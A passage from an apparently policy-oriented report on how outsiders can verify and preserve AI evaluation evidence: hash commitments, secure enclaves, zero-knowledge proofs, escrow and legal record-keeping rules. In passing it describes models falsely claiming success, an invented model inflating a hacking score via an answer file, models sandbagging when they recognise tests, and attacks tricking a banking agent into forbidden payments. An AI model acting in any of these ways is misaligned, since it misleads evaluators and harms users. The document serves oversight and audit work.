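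Chen and colleagues published their data and the models' responses, so anyone can still see that all their numbers were prime and that the models skipped the divisions. But the saved responses can't show how the models would have handled composite numbers, because the study didn't include any. Transcripts also need lasting storage, perhaps with a third party. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to run and store tests, to close on 30 November 2026.

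#### Test the nearest snapshot

The developer's recommended replacement is often a poor choice for a replication on a related model, because the developer picks it for customers who want something better. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for o3 in August 2026, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. The outsider should look for the versions closest in date and design, preferably one from before the withdrawn version and one from after it. If both falsely claim success in about 12 per cent of tasks, the original figure is plausible. If neither does, the finding applies to those versions and doesn't refute the report, because even close relatives can behave differently. GPT-4's response to a jailbreak changed greatly in three months.

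Claims about what a model can do carry over to its successor somewhat better than other claims. If a more capable successor can't do a dangerous task, even with its safeguards disabled and good tools available, then the older model probably couldn't either. But a successor's success doesn't show that the older model could do the task, because that success may come from whatever the developer improved.

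#### Repeat the test on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is the only option that nobody can withdraw. An outside researcher can download the weights and record their hash so that anyone can repeat the work years later. If the open-weight model also makes false claims, the behaviour isn't peculiar to Heron. If it makes none, the researcher can still read its transcripts to see whether the judge wrongly flags honest reports. But the rate of false claims in another company's model can't confirm or refute Heron's rate of 12 per cent.

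If the original evaluator published an open-weight model's score alongside Heron's, the outsider can still check their copy of the test after Heron is withdrawn, by running the open-weight model and comparing its score with the published one. They should run it on their own machines if possible, since a hosting company may have altered the weights, as Gao and colleagues found at eleven of the endpoints they studied.

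## Proving what was run without revealing the model

A developer can keep its weights secret, and an evaluator its questions, and still give outsiders evidence of what happened in a test. Each can publish a cryptographic commitment to its secret files, so it can't later pass off different files as the originals. To provide evidence that those files produced the reported score, they can run the test in a protected area of a processor, or the developer can produce a mathematical proof of the result.

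### Committing to a file

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer commit to a set of model weights without revealing them publicly. The developer computes a hash of the weights and publishes it before the test. If there is a later dispute, the developer shows the weights file to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

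An evaluator can commit to its questions and analysis plan in the same way, so that it can't choose a scoring rule after seeing the results. The choice of rule can change a result substantially, as the treatment of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

Short files need an extra precaution. If the secret is a whole-number pass mark from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 numbers and see which one matches. The evaluator therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until the reveal.

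The evaluator may also want to reveal one question and keep the rest secret. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which it builds by hashing every question, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash remains, which it publishes. A tree for 200 questions has eight levels of pairing, so the evaluator can prove that a question was in the set by revealing it with eight other hashes.

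A commitment doesn't show that anybody ran the test. A dishonest evaluator could also commit to ten analysis plans and reveal only the one that suited it. Commitments should therefore go into a public log that shows their dates and how many each party made.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust each other can use one.

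1. **The chip maker vouches for the chip.** It builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates for the genuine keys.

2. **The enclave starts.** The processor creates a temporary key to encrypt the memory. It also hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware to the test program.

3. **The chip signs the hashes.** The signed report is a hardware attestation.

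4. **Each party checks the report.** It verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. The report also has to include a random number that the party has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

5. **Each party uploads its files** through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can open.

6. **The enclave runs the approved code**, releases the agreed outputs and shuts down.

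The comparison in step 4 works only if the parties know which software produces which hash. Anyone who compiles the published source code must therefore get an identical file. The lowest layers of firmware are closed-source, so both parties have to trust the chip maker for those.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended the idea to the model's eventual users. Their system publishes the score and hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions in a public log. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that the model's weights match the audited hash before running it. The customer receives the answer with an attestation that it came from the audited model.

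The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, the type of processor that normally runs large models, so the prototype produced only 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but their price table suggests this is the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of 12 cents.

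Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves, which removes most of that overhead. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5 per cent for Nvidia's H100.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, software that lets organisations compute on data without sharing it. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 rehearsal of an enclave evaluation with the UK institute and Anthropic. Neither side risked anything secret, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

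The first evaluation with real secrets came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

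| Organisation | What it supplied | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs the model, on Google's own cloud | Neither the prompts nor the responses |
| MLCommons | Reserve prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed | Its own prompts, but not the weights |
| AVERI | Staff who encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and judged them | The prompts and responses, but not the weights |
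| Singapore's AI safety institute | Prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore | Its prompts and the responses, but not the weights |

The MLCommons prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on a single H100, so the announcement's description of it as "frontier-class" is an overstatement. Trask and colleagues say larger models will need clusters of enclaves.

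#### Who had to trust Google

Each side also had code it wanted to hide, and hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. PySyft lets a party black out parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that those parts call only approved functions. A function that adds two lists of numbers, for example, can't send data anywhere.

Google could not fully meet this condition. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check automatically. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

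These exceptions matter because Google owned both the machine and the model under test. The usual argument for trusting enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break one, and they have little reason to. A cloud company that also owns the model may have more reason. There is no sign that Google read the prompts, but an evaluator with a more sensitive test should want another company to host it.

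#### What the pilot established

The technical report contains no scores, so the public learned nothing from it about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pilot did show that a large developer's lawyers and security staff would approve such a test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Everyone who wrote the report works for an organisation that took part, but they disclose the exceptions plainly.

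MLCommons can probably use the same prompts again, which is the main practical benefit. If the prompts had gone through Google's ordinary API, MLCommons would have had to rely on a promise that Google wouldn't log them or train on them. But Google can't read the responses either, so it can't find a mistake in AVERI's scoring unless AVERI shows it some of the responses.

### Looking inside a model without taking it away

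The evaluators of Gemini had only black-box access. Black-box tests can miss abilities that a model suppresses, or dangerous knowledge that a developer has only partly removed. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to also give evaluators access to a model's internal computations.

The model would run in an enclave, and the evaluator would study it through a standard interface that provides useful signals but not the weights. Every result would leave through a "governed egress pipeline", designed to limit how much anyone could learn about the model from it. The paper also describes three ways to set up the facility, which differ in whom the parties have to trust.

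Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried a similar design. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had earlier argued for this kind of access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), an evaluator could record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and trace which parts of the model handle a given prompt. The evaluator could also compute gradients with respect to the input, which indicate the words in a prompt that influenced the answer.

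Exports need strict limits because a model's internal activations are large and revealing. Suppose Heron, the invented model, has 500 billion weights of one byte each, or 500 gigabytes. If it computes 10,000 two-byte activations in each of 100 layers, every token produces 2 megabytes of them. After 250,000 tokens, an evaluator who exported them all would have as much data as the weights contain. By comparison, recording whether Heron passed each of 200 tasks takes only 25 bytes.

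The amount of data an evaluator takes out is only a rough guide to risk, since a few well-chosen gradients could reveal more about a model than gigabytes of ordinary text. The rules on what evaluators can take out therefore have to cover the type of data as well as the amount. If the developer applies those rules and an evaluator finds signs of deception in Heron's activations, the developer can withhold the evidence from the public, much as it could redact a written report. A neutral party should apply the rules instead, and the evaluator should be free to say what it wasn't allowed to take out.

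Pour Demain's trial suggests that speed won't be a serious obstacle. It used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. The enclave protections slowed the model by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent when the evaluators' tools were recording activations. Most of the extra delay arose because the tools made the main processor send the GPU its instructions one at a time over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells the enclaves used in the trial, think a better design could avoid some of that delay.

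The ICML paper presents the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface for evaluators still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### Attacks on the hardware

Everything an enclave proves depends on the chip. If somebody extracts a chip's secret key, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, an attacker can sign a false report that looks genuine.

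Researchers have repeatedly broken enclave protections in less drastic ways. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that read secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, disrupt the enclave with malicious interrupts, or make two memory addresses point to the same place. Chip makers can fix many of these flaws with new firmware. The attestation identifies the firmware version, so an evaluator can refuse one with a known flaw. But a flaw discovered later would cast doubt on certificates already issued.

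Physical attacks are harder to rule out. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an Nvidia white paper that excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the H100's protections. The data centre's owner is best placed to carry out such an attack, which is another reason for the developer not to host the test. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports a security firm's examination of the same kind of Google Cloud machine used in the Gemini pilot. The firm found that the basic protections worked as intended, but it found weaknesses that need fixing.

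An enclave also protects only the copy inside it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* excludes risks elsewhere, such as an insecure backup of the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. This makes the score more trustworthy but the weights less safe. Suppose there are three platforms, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious break. A reader who insists that all three agree would be fooled only if all three were broken, a chance of 0.0008 per cent. But the weights would leak if any one were broken, and the chance of that rises from 2 per cent with one platform to nearly 6 per cent with three.

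### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip maker. It is a file that lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement would be that a model with a certain hash gave certain answers.

Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Suppose somebody multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and claims that the answer has rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). The last number should be 12, and a sceptic can find the error without redoing the multiplication.

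1. Pick two random numbers, say 1 and 5.
2. Multiply the second matrix by them, which gives (2, 16), and multiply the first matrix by that, which gives (34, 70).
3. Multiply the claimed answer by the same two numbers, which gives (34, 75).

The results differ, so the claim is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If the sceptic does the arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion and picks the numbers from that whole range, a wrong answer has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks on committed numbers, so the sceptic never needs to see the matrices. To make the proof zero-knowledge, they also mask the numbers they reveal with random ones.

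South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to whole evaluations.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic operations. A setup program turns this list into a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
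3. For each answer, it generates a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to that question.
4. It publishes all the proofs, or combines them into one that reveals only the score.
5. Anyone can check the result with the small key.

This method protects the developer much better than the evaluator. The developer has to run the model, so it sees the questions, and a double-blind test therefore still needs an enclave or something like it. The public may not see the questions, but South and colleagues admit that a score on questions nobody else knows means little by itself.

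#### Cost and size

The largest language model that South and colleagues measured had only 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. Proving a test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken 32 days on one machine. The technology has since improved quickly.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed the 2024 system zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a prover for a 32-billion-parameter model and summarises FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that has proved the output of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

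| System | Model size | What it proved | Proving time | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 1 token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM, timed in 2026 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion | Most of the work on 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes, after about half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 1.5 minutes | No |
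| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after a passage of 1,024 | About 9 seconds a passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the table is more useful for comparing the sizes reached than the speeds. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI in use, rated such proofs as still needing research because demonstrations existed only for small models. FlashProve makes that reason out of date. The review's other objection, cost, still applies to everyday use. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

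But an evaluation is much smaller than a commercial service, and the developer has to prove it only once. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 test answers of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. A sceptic could check the proofs on one processor core in a little over five hours. Sable isn't suitable for a secret model, because closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Still, cost no longer seems a good reason to dismiss proofs for short question-and-answer tests.

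Tests of agents are harder to prove. Heron's 200 hacking tasks, at up to 10 million tokens each, could use 2 billion tokens, which would cost about $31,000 at Sable's price. A proof of those tokens wouldn't cover what the command line did or whether the target machine was actually compromised. South and colleagues point out that proving that even a short program works, without revealing it, is much harder than proving that the model wrote it.

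#### A stand-in for the real model

These systems prove computations done in integer arithmetic, whereas commercial models use rounded decimals, whose results can vary slightly from run to run. The developer therefore has to convert the model into an integer version, and the proof applies to that version.

The conversion changes the model's behaviour somewhat. On a sample of Wikipedia text, Sable's integer model and the original ranked the same token as most likely 86.3 per cent of the time. On two common benchmarks, however, the integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. A proof that integer Heron scored 30 per cent would therefore be decent evidence that the original is below its 40 per cent threshold, but a score of 39 would be weak evidence.

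Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to prove the original computation instead, by checking random samples of it and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Stricter settings could lower that limit to a tenth, but each proof would then take about 6.6 times as much computation. So far Song has produced complete proofs only for models much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

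### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a certificate proves that the file with hash 9f3c solved 60 of 200 tasks. A reader still doesn't know whether customers are using that file. Schnabl and colleagues' system addresses this by attesting every reply, but the developer would have to serve its product from enclaves. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge individual answers by demanding proof that the committed model produced them. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 10 per cent of requests, 30 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it. The challenges wouldn't reveal a change in the filters or the system prompt unless the company had committed to those too.

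*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes how a valid proof can cover committed weights that do only trivial computation, so a proof that a very large file produced an answer doesn't show that a very large model computed it.

A proof also cannot improve a bad test, since an attested result is, as South and colleagues write, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If Heron failed because the token budget was too small, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, the certificate would still record the failure accurately. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. An enclave built like the ICML design could provide that access, but not one that releases only a score.

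A developer could also obtain genuine certificates for many versions of Heron and publish only the most reassuring one. Cryptography can prevent this only if the developer has to log every test before it starts.

These methods therefore solve only part of the problem of confidential testing. They are very good at establishing which files produced a number, and in most pre-release tests outsiders have had to take developers' word for that. But the most serious doubts about a claim that a model lacks a capability are usually about whether testers tried hard enough to elicit it, and a certificate for a weak test could easily lead people to trust the test more than they should.

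### From commitment to certificate

Suppose Heron's developer and its evaluator had used an enclave for the hacking test of March 2026.

On 2 March, the developer enters the hash of checkpoint 41 in a public log. The evaluator enters hashes of the 200 tasks, the harness and the analysis plan, each computed with a secret random number added to the input. The plan allows one attempt per task and 10 million tokens per task.

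On 4 March, the evaluator and the developer agree on what may leave the enclave. The public will get the number of tasks solved. The evaluator will get the transcripts, encrypted so that only its staff can read them, and the developer will get only the score.

**9 March.** A cloud company with no stake in either party starts the enclave and records the start in the log. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, so without that entry someone could secretly abandon a test that was going badly. Both parties check the attestation. The software matches, but the firmware is an old version with a known flaw, so they stop, update it and start again, and the log shows both attempts.

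On 10 March, both parties upload their files, and the enclave hashes them to confirm that they match the commitments. The target machines for the hacking tasks also run inside the enclave, with no internet connection.

On 14 March, the run ends and the enclave signs the result. The evaluator reveals the analysis plan and its random number, and publishes the certificate.

| Entry on the certificate | Content | What an outsider can check |
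|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint 41, hash beginning 9f3c | The hash matches the log entry of 2 March |
| Tasks and harness | Two hashes | The hashes match the log, though the files stay secret |
| Analysis plan | Full text and random number | Hashing them gives the logged commitment |
| Settings | Filters off, one attempt, 10 million tokens a task | They match the plan |
| Enclave | Hashes of the software, and the firmware version | Compiling the source gives the same hashes, and the firmware has no known flaw |
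| Result | 60 of 200 solved | The signature leads back to a genuine chip |

In April the evaluator's staff read the transcripts and discover the six successes that came from the answer file. The certificate is still valid, because the harness did count 60 successes, but the evaluator publishes a corrected score of 54. In May the developer releases Heron and publishes the hash of its weights. The hash begins with 71bd and doesn't match the one in the certificate, so the certificate doesn't cover the model on sale.

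## Depositing the evidence for later examination

A certificate can prove which files produced a score, but nobody can examine those files once their owners delete them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the same problem for cases where a developer changes a model after an auditor has tested it before release.

Escrow could keep the evidence available for later examination. The developer and the evaluator would deposit their evaluation artefacts with a third party, who would release them or give access to them only under agreed conditions. The idea comes from commercial software. A customer who depends on a supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

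### What exists so far

As of December 2026, there seems to be no working escrow service for frontier AI evaluations and no published proposal for the whole arrangement. The closest proposal is the network of secure review hosts that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for their middle disclosure tier. They designed it for peer review, which lasts months, but a deposit may have to last ten years.

Other papers supply parts of a design. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes an "attested evaluation bundle" for public agencies that use a model to help judge grant applications. The bundle would let auditors check that an agency used the declared model, while keeping the scoring criteria hidden from applicants who might tailor their applications to the model. The paper acknowledges that the bundle can't show that the model judged well.

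The remaining parts have to come from other fields. Software escrow has rules for when an agent releases a deposit, and economists have long used confidential tax and business records under supervision.

### What to deposit

Whether to deposit the model weights is the hardest decision, because they are the developer's most valuable property. A developer might prefer to deposit only a hash of the weights, but if the weights are later deleted, nobody can recover them from the hash.

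*ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking fine-tuning work that a customer has outsourced, shows what a deposit can support without the large files. Its archive contains 1,689 source files, but gives only the locations and hashes of 172 large files of checkpoints and training states. Readers can inspect the recorded decisions and recompute the summaries. To rerun all the audits, they would also need the missing files, matching versions of the models and data, and compatible processors and software. The researchers used openly available models, so secrecy was presumably not the reason the large files were left out.

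Everything else in a deposit is smaller and easier to hand over. An examiner needs the harness, the questions, the transcripts, the scoring rule, and the agreement between the developer and the evaluator, which shows what each side was allowed to withhold.

#### APort Vault: a release with some transcripts missing

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) had to publish a result without all the transcripts. In a public competition with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to trick an AI agent at a simulated bank into sending them money. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, with and without a separate program that checked each transfer against a payment policy. The main results come from three policy levels that permit some recipients and forbid others. The models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

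The public dataset has a row for each of the 225,964 completed runs, but Uchibeke withheld the transcripts of one model, GLM-5.3, under the terms of its provider, Z.ai. GLM-5.3's rows still record whether it requested a transfer, whether the recipient was on the approved list, and whether the payment broke the policy, so anyone can reproduce the headline figures exactly. A recount of successful payments comes out 34 short of 53,891 at the three main levels, and 390 short of 5,362 at a fourth level where the policy allowed no payments, because some of GLM-5.3's payments are missing. Readers also can't check the outcomes recorded for GLM-5.3 against its conversations.

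The headline finding held up because the outcome was simple enough for software to record: whether money went to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke also had two judge models read the transcripts, and one of them missed 35.6 per cent of the confirmed violations. If the finding had relied on that judge, the rows would have preserved its mistakes, and only the transcripts could have revealed them. When a finding is about lying or scheming, somebody has to interpret what the model wrote, so the deposit needs the full transcripts. It should also include the judge's original verdicts, because the judge may be a hosted model that its developer later withdraws.

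The rows also have to show which competition session each run came from, because attacks from the same session tend to resemble each other. The 69,297 runs with the check came from 790 sessions. One session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments made without the check. By the rule of three, 790 independent sessions give an upper bound of 3/790, or 0.38 per cent. An analyst who didn't know about the sessions might calculate 3/69,297 and report a bound about 88 times lower.

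Outsiders have a particular reason to rerun this analysis, since Uchibeke founded the company that makes the payment check. But the paper's instructions are inconsistent. According to one passage, the agreement between the two judges can't be recomputed without a private copy of the data, while another lists the same figures among those anyone can check. This looks like an ordinary slip, but it could waste a lot of an examiner's time years later. Someone other than the depositor should try to reproduce the result from the files before the deposit closes.

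### Who holds the deposit

| Holder | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already protects the weights, so no new copy exists | Can delete or alter evidence against itself |
| Evaluator | Understands the test and already has the transcripts | May close, run out of money or want to protect its own reputation |
| Government body | Has secure buildings and legal powers | Political change, and requests under public-records laws |
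| Independent host | Has no stake in the result | Needs steady funding and staff with the right expertise |

Sometimes only one party has the transcripts. When outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, Google did not log or keep their inputs and outputs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This kept the evaluators' questions secret but left the evaluators with the only copy of the transcripts. Nobody could re-analyse the test if they lost that copy, or tell if they had altered it.

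An evaluator's transcripts can be checked against a second copy kept by the developer. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of who can audit the records that AI agents produce, routed one group of runs through its own logging program and later retrieved the provider's stored copies of the 708 model calls in those runs. It released both sets with a script that compares them byte by byte. An evaluator with secret questions wouldn't want the developer to store them, but the developer's server could sign a hash of each exchange and then delete the text. An examiner could later use the signed hashes to confirm that the evaluator's transcripts were genuine.

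A state office that held test transcripts would probably need an exemption from public-records law, or a journalist or a rival company could request them. New York has made such an exemption for developers' reports of serious AI incidents.

#### A network of secure review hosts

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose spreading the work across national AI safety institutes, evaluators such as METR and the Centre for AI Safety, and university laboratories that can handle sensitive material. The conference's senior programme committee would choose each host by subject. A claim about biological weapons would go to an institute with chemists and biologists, and one about hacking would go to METR or a similar specialist. If no host were a clear match, two would share the review.

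A single host could run out of capacity, lack the right experts or lose its funding after an election. In a network, hosts might apply different standards, so a central panel would audit a sample of their decisions. The committee would assign hosts so that authors couldn't choose the most lenient one. Authors would have seven days to request a different host, for instance because of a conflict of interest.

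The reviewers would log in to the host's secure system, which would record their access, and they couldn't keep local copies. They couldn't review a paper if they had written another with its authors in the past five years or received money from the submitting organisation in the past two. Each paper would take the reviewers 40 to 60 hours in total, so a pilot with five papers would take 200 to 300 hours.

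The sample package for the fictional Frontier-7B is a useful template for a deposit. It contains the full set of prompts and their origin, the judge's instructions, the reasons for the danger threshold, the score for every prompt and some records of the model's activations. Reviewers get a hash of the checkpoint and instructions for accessing it, but not the weights themselves, so the developer would still have to keep the model running.

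The rules for handling this material set no storage period, and the confidentiality agreements would end when the conference published or rejected the paper. The sample summary says qualified researchers will have access, but it leaves the procedure blank. Before the network could serve as an escrow, someone would have to write that procedure, pay for storage and decide what happens if a host closes. METR evaluates many of the models whose evidence it might hold, so it could reasonably store other evaluators' deposits but not its own.

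### When the deposit opens

The simplest way to decide when a deposit opens is to agree on a date in advance. Under terms like those in OpenAI's contract excerpts, an evaluator could discuss much of a test after two years, but by then the developer might have deleted the checkpoint and the evaluator might have deleted its transcripts. The deposit should open on the agreed date unless somebody gives a specific reason for delay, because requiring the developer's consent would give it a veto. Dangerous material, such as a model's successful answer about a pathogen, could stay closed for longer while the rest opened.

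Investigators need much faster access after an accident. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) have to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and ten for a death. A final report, including an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Investigators would want to know whether pre-release tests had shown the same behaviour, so a host that took three months to approve access would be too slow.

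A dispute is harder to define. If any critic could open a deposit, rivals would do so to look through a company's files, but if both parties had to agree, a serious objection might never be examined. A sensible rule would require the critic to name the disputed claim, the suspected error and the file that could settle the question. For example, a critic who suspected that Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, had found an answer file could ask for a search of the 200 transcripts and would not need the weights.

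A private agreement generally doesn't prevent a court from ordering the holder of deposited evidence to produce it. The parties should therefore choose a holder in a country whose courts they trust, and require it to tell them about any order it may lawfully disclose. They can then ask the court to keep the test questions out of the public record.

### What an examiner may take away

Economists have dealt with this problem for years, because they often study records they can't publish, such as individual tax returns. In France, a secure data centre called CASD gives approved researchers remote access to such records. A certification service called cascad, founded by French academics, checks results based on them. Its reviewer works inside the secure system, so the data never leave the centre. The reviewer runs the author's code on the data and compares the output with the tables and figures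 in the paper. Cascad then issues a certificate that gives readers a grade for how closely they match.

The American Economic Association has a related rule for its journals, whose data editor checks authors' code and data before publication. Authors who use restricted data still have to deposit their code and explain how others can apply for access to the data. If they can't publish the data, they have to preserve it for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone trying to replicate the work. When the data editor's team can't get access, it may ask a third party that has it, such as cascad, to run the code.

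An equivalent service for AI evaluations could start with re-analysis. A reviewer would run the evaluator's scoring code on the deposited transcripts. An ordinary computer is enough for this unless a judge model does the scoring. Re-analysis would catch arithmetic errors and missing runs, but a cascad certificate shows only that the code and data produce the published numbers. To find Heron's six tainted successes, the reviewer would have to read the transcripts, which requires permission.

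The host should check everything an examiner wants to take out. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose publishing a statement of 200 to 500 words for each paper, with the reviewers' caveats but none of the secret content. For an escrow, the examiner should also be free to publish corrected scores and the number of affected runs. For example, reporting that six of the 60 successes came from an answer file reveals nothing about how to hack a network. If the host blocks something, the examiner should be able to tell readers what kind of material it was.

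The host should also register each examination publicly before it begins, so that a developer can't publish only the most flattering of several.

### What the law requires companies to keep

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to requiring the records that an escrow would need. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that the legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers of the largest models to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. But they had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", and the bill gave outsiders no right to see it.

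The duty was removed from the final act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments bring it closer to California's law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026) records that she signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

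The final text, published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the earlier article. Large developers will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If they redact such a document, they will have to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

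That last rule is the closest thing to escrow that remains in the law, but it covers only text that a company wrote and then redacted. A developer that summarises a test in two sentences has redacted nothing, so the rule doesn't oblige it to keep the transcripts. A new state office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, and might ask for test records. Until it does, New York's law will do little to preserve the evidence behind a finding.

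#### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's code goes further. A company that signs it must give the AI Office a report, before releasing a model, on how it ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. The company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days in some cases, and can redact it only where national security law requires. The company must also keep a detailed description of the evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The code's separate transparency chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same period for earlier versions of the model's documentation.

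The report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an official drew five of Heron's 200 transcripts at random, the chance of missing all six that involved the answer file would be 86 per cent. The official would have to draw 78 transcripts to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample later, but this helps only if the company still has the transcripts.

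The ten-year rule does not clearly require a company to have the transcripts and the harness, because a detailed description of an evaluation could leave them out. The weights have even less protection. Companies have to guard them against theft until they publish or securely delete them, so a company can meet that duty by deleting a model it no longer wants.

Outsiders get less than the AI Office. They see a summary, which companies have to publish only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks. The code is also voluntary, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdrew would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act, but could propose another way of doing so.

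### Storing a trillion parameters

Suppose Heron's developer builds a larger model, Kestrel, with one trillion parameters of two bytes each. An evaluator gives it the same 200 hacking tasks, again with up to 10 million tokens a task, and the two parties agree to deposit everything.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |
| Harness and copies of the target machines | Assumed | 50 gigabytes |
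| Transcripts | 200 × 10 million tokens × about 4 bytes | Up to 8 gigabytes |
| Questions, scores, scoring code and agreement | Assumed | Under 1 gigabyte |

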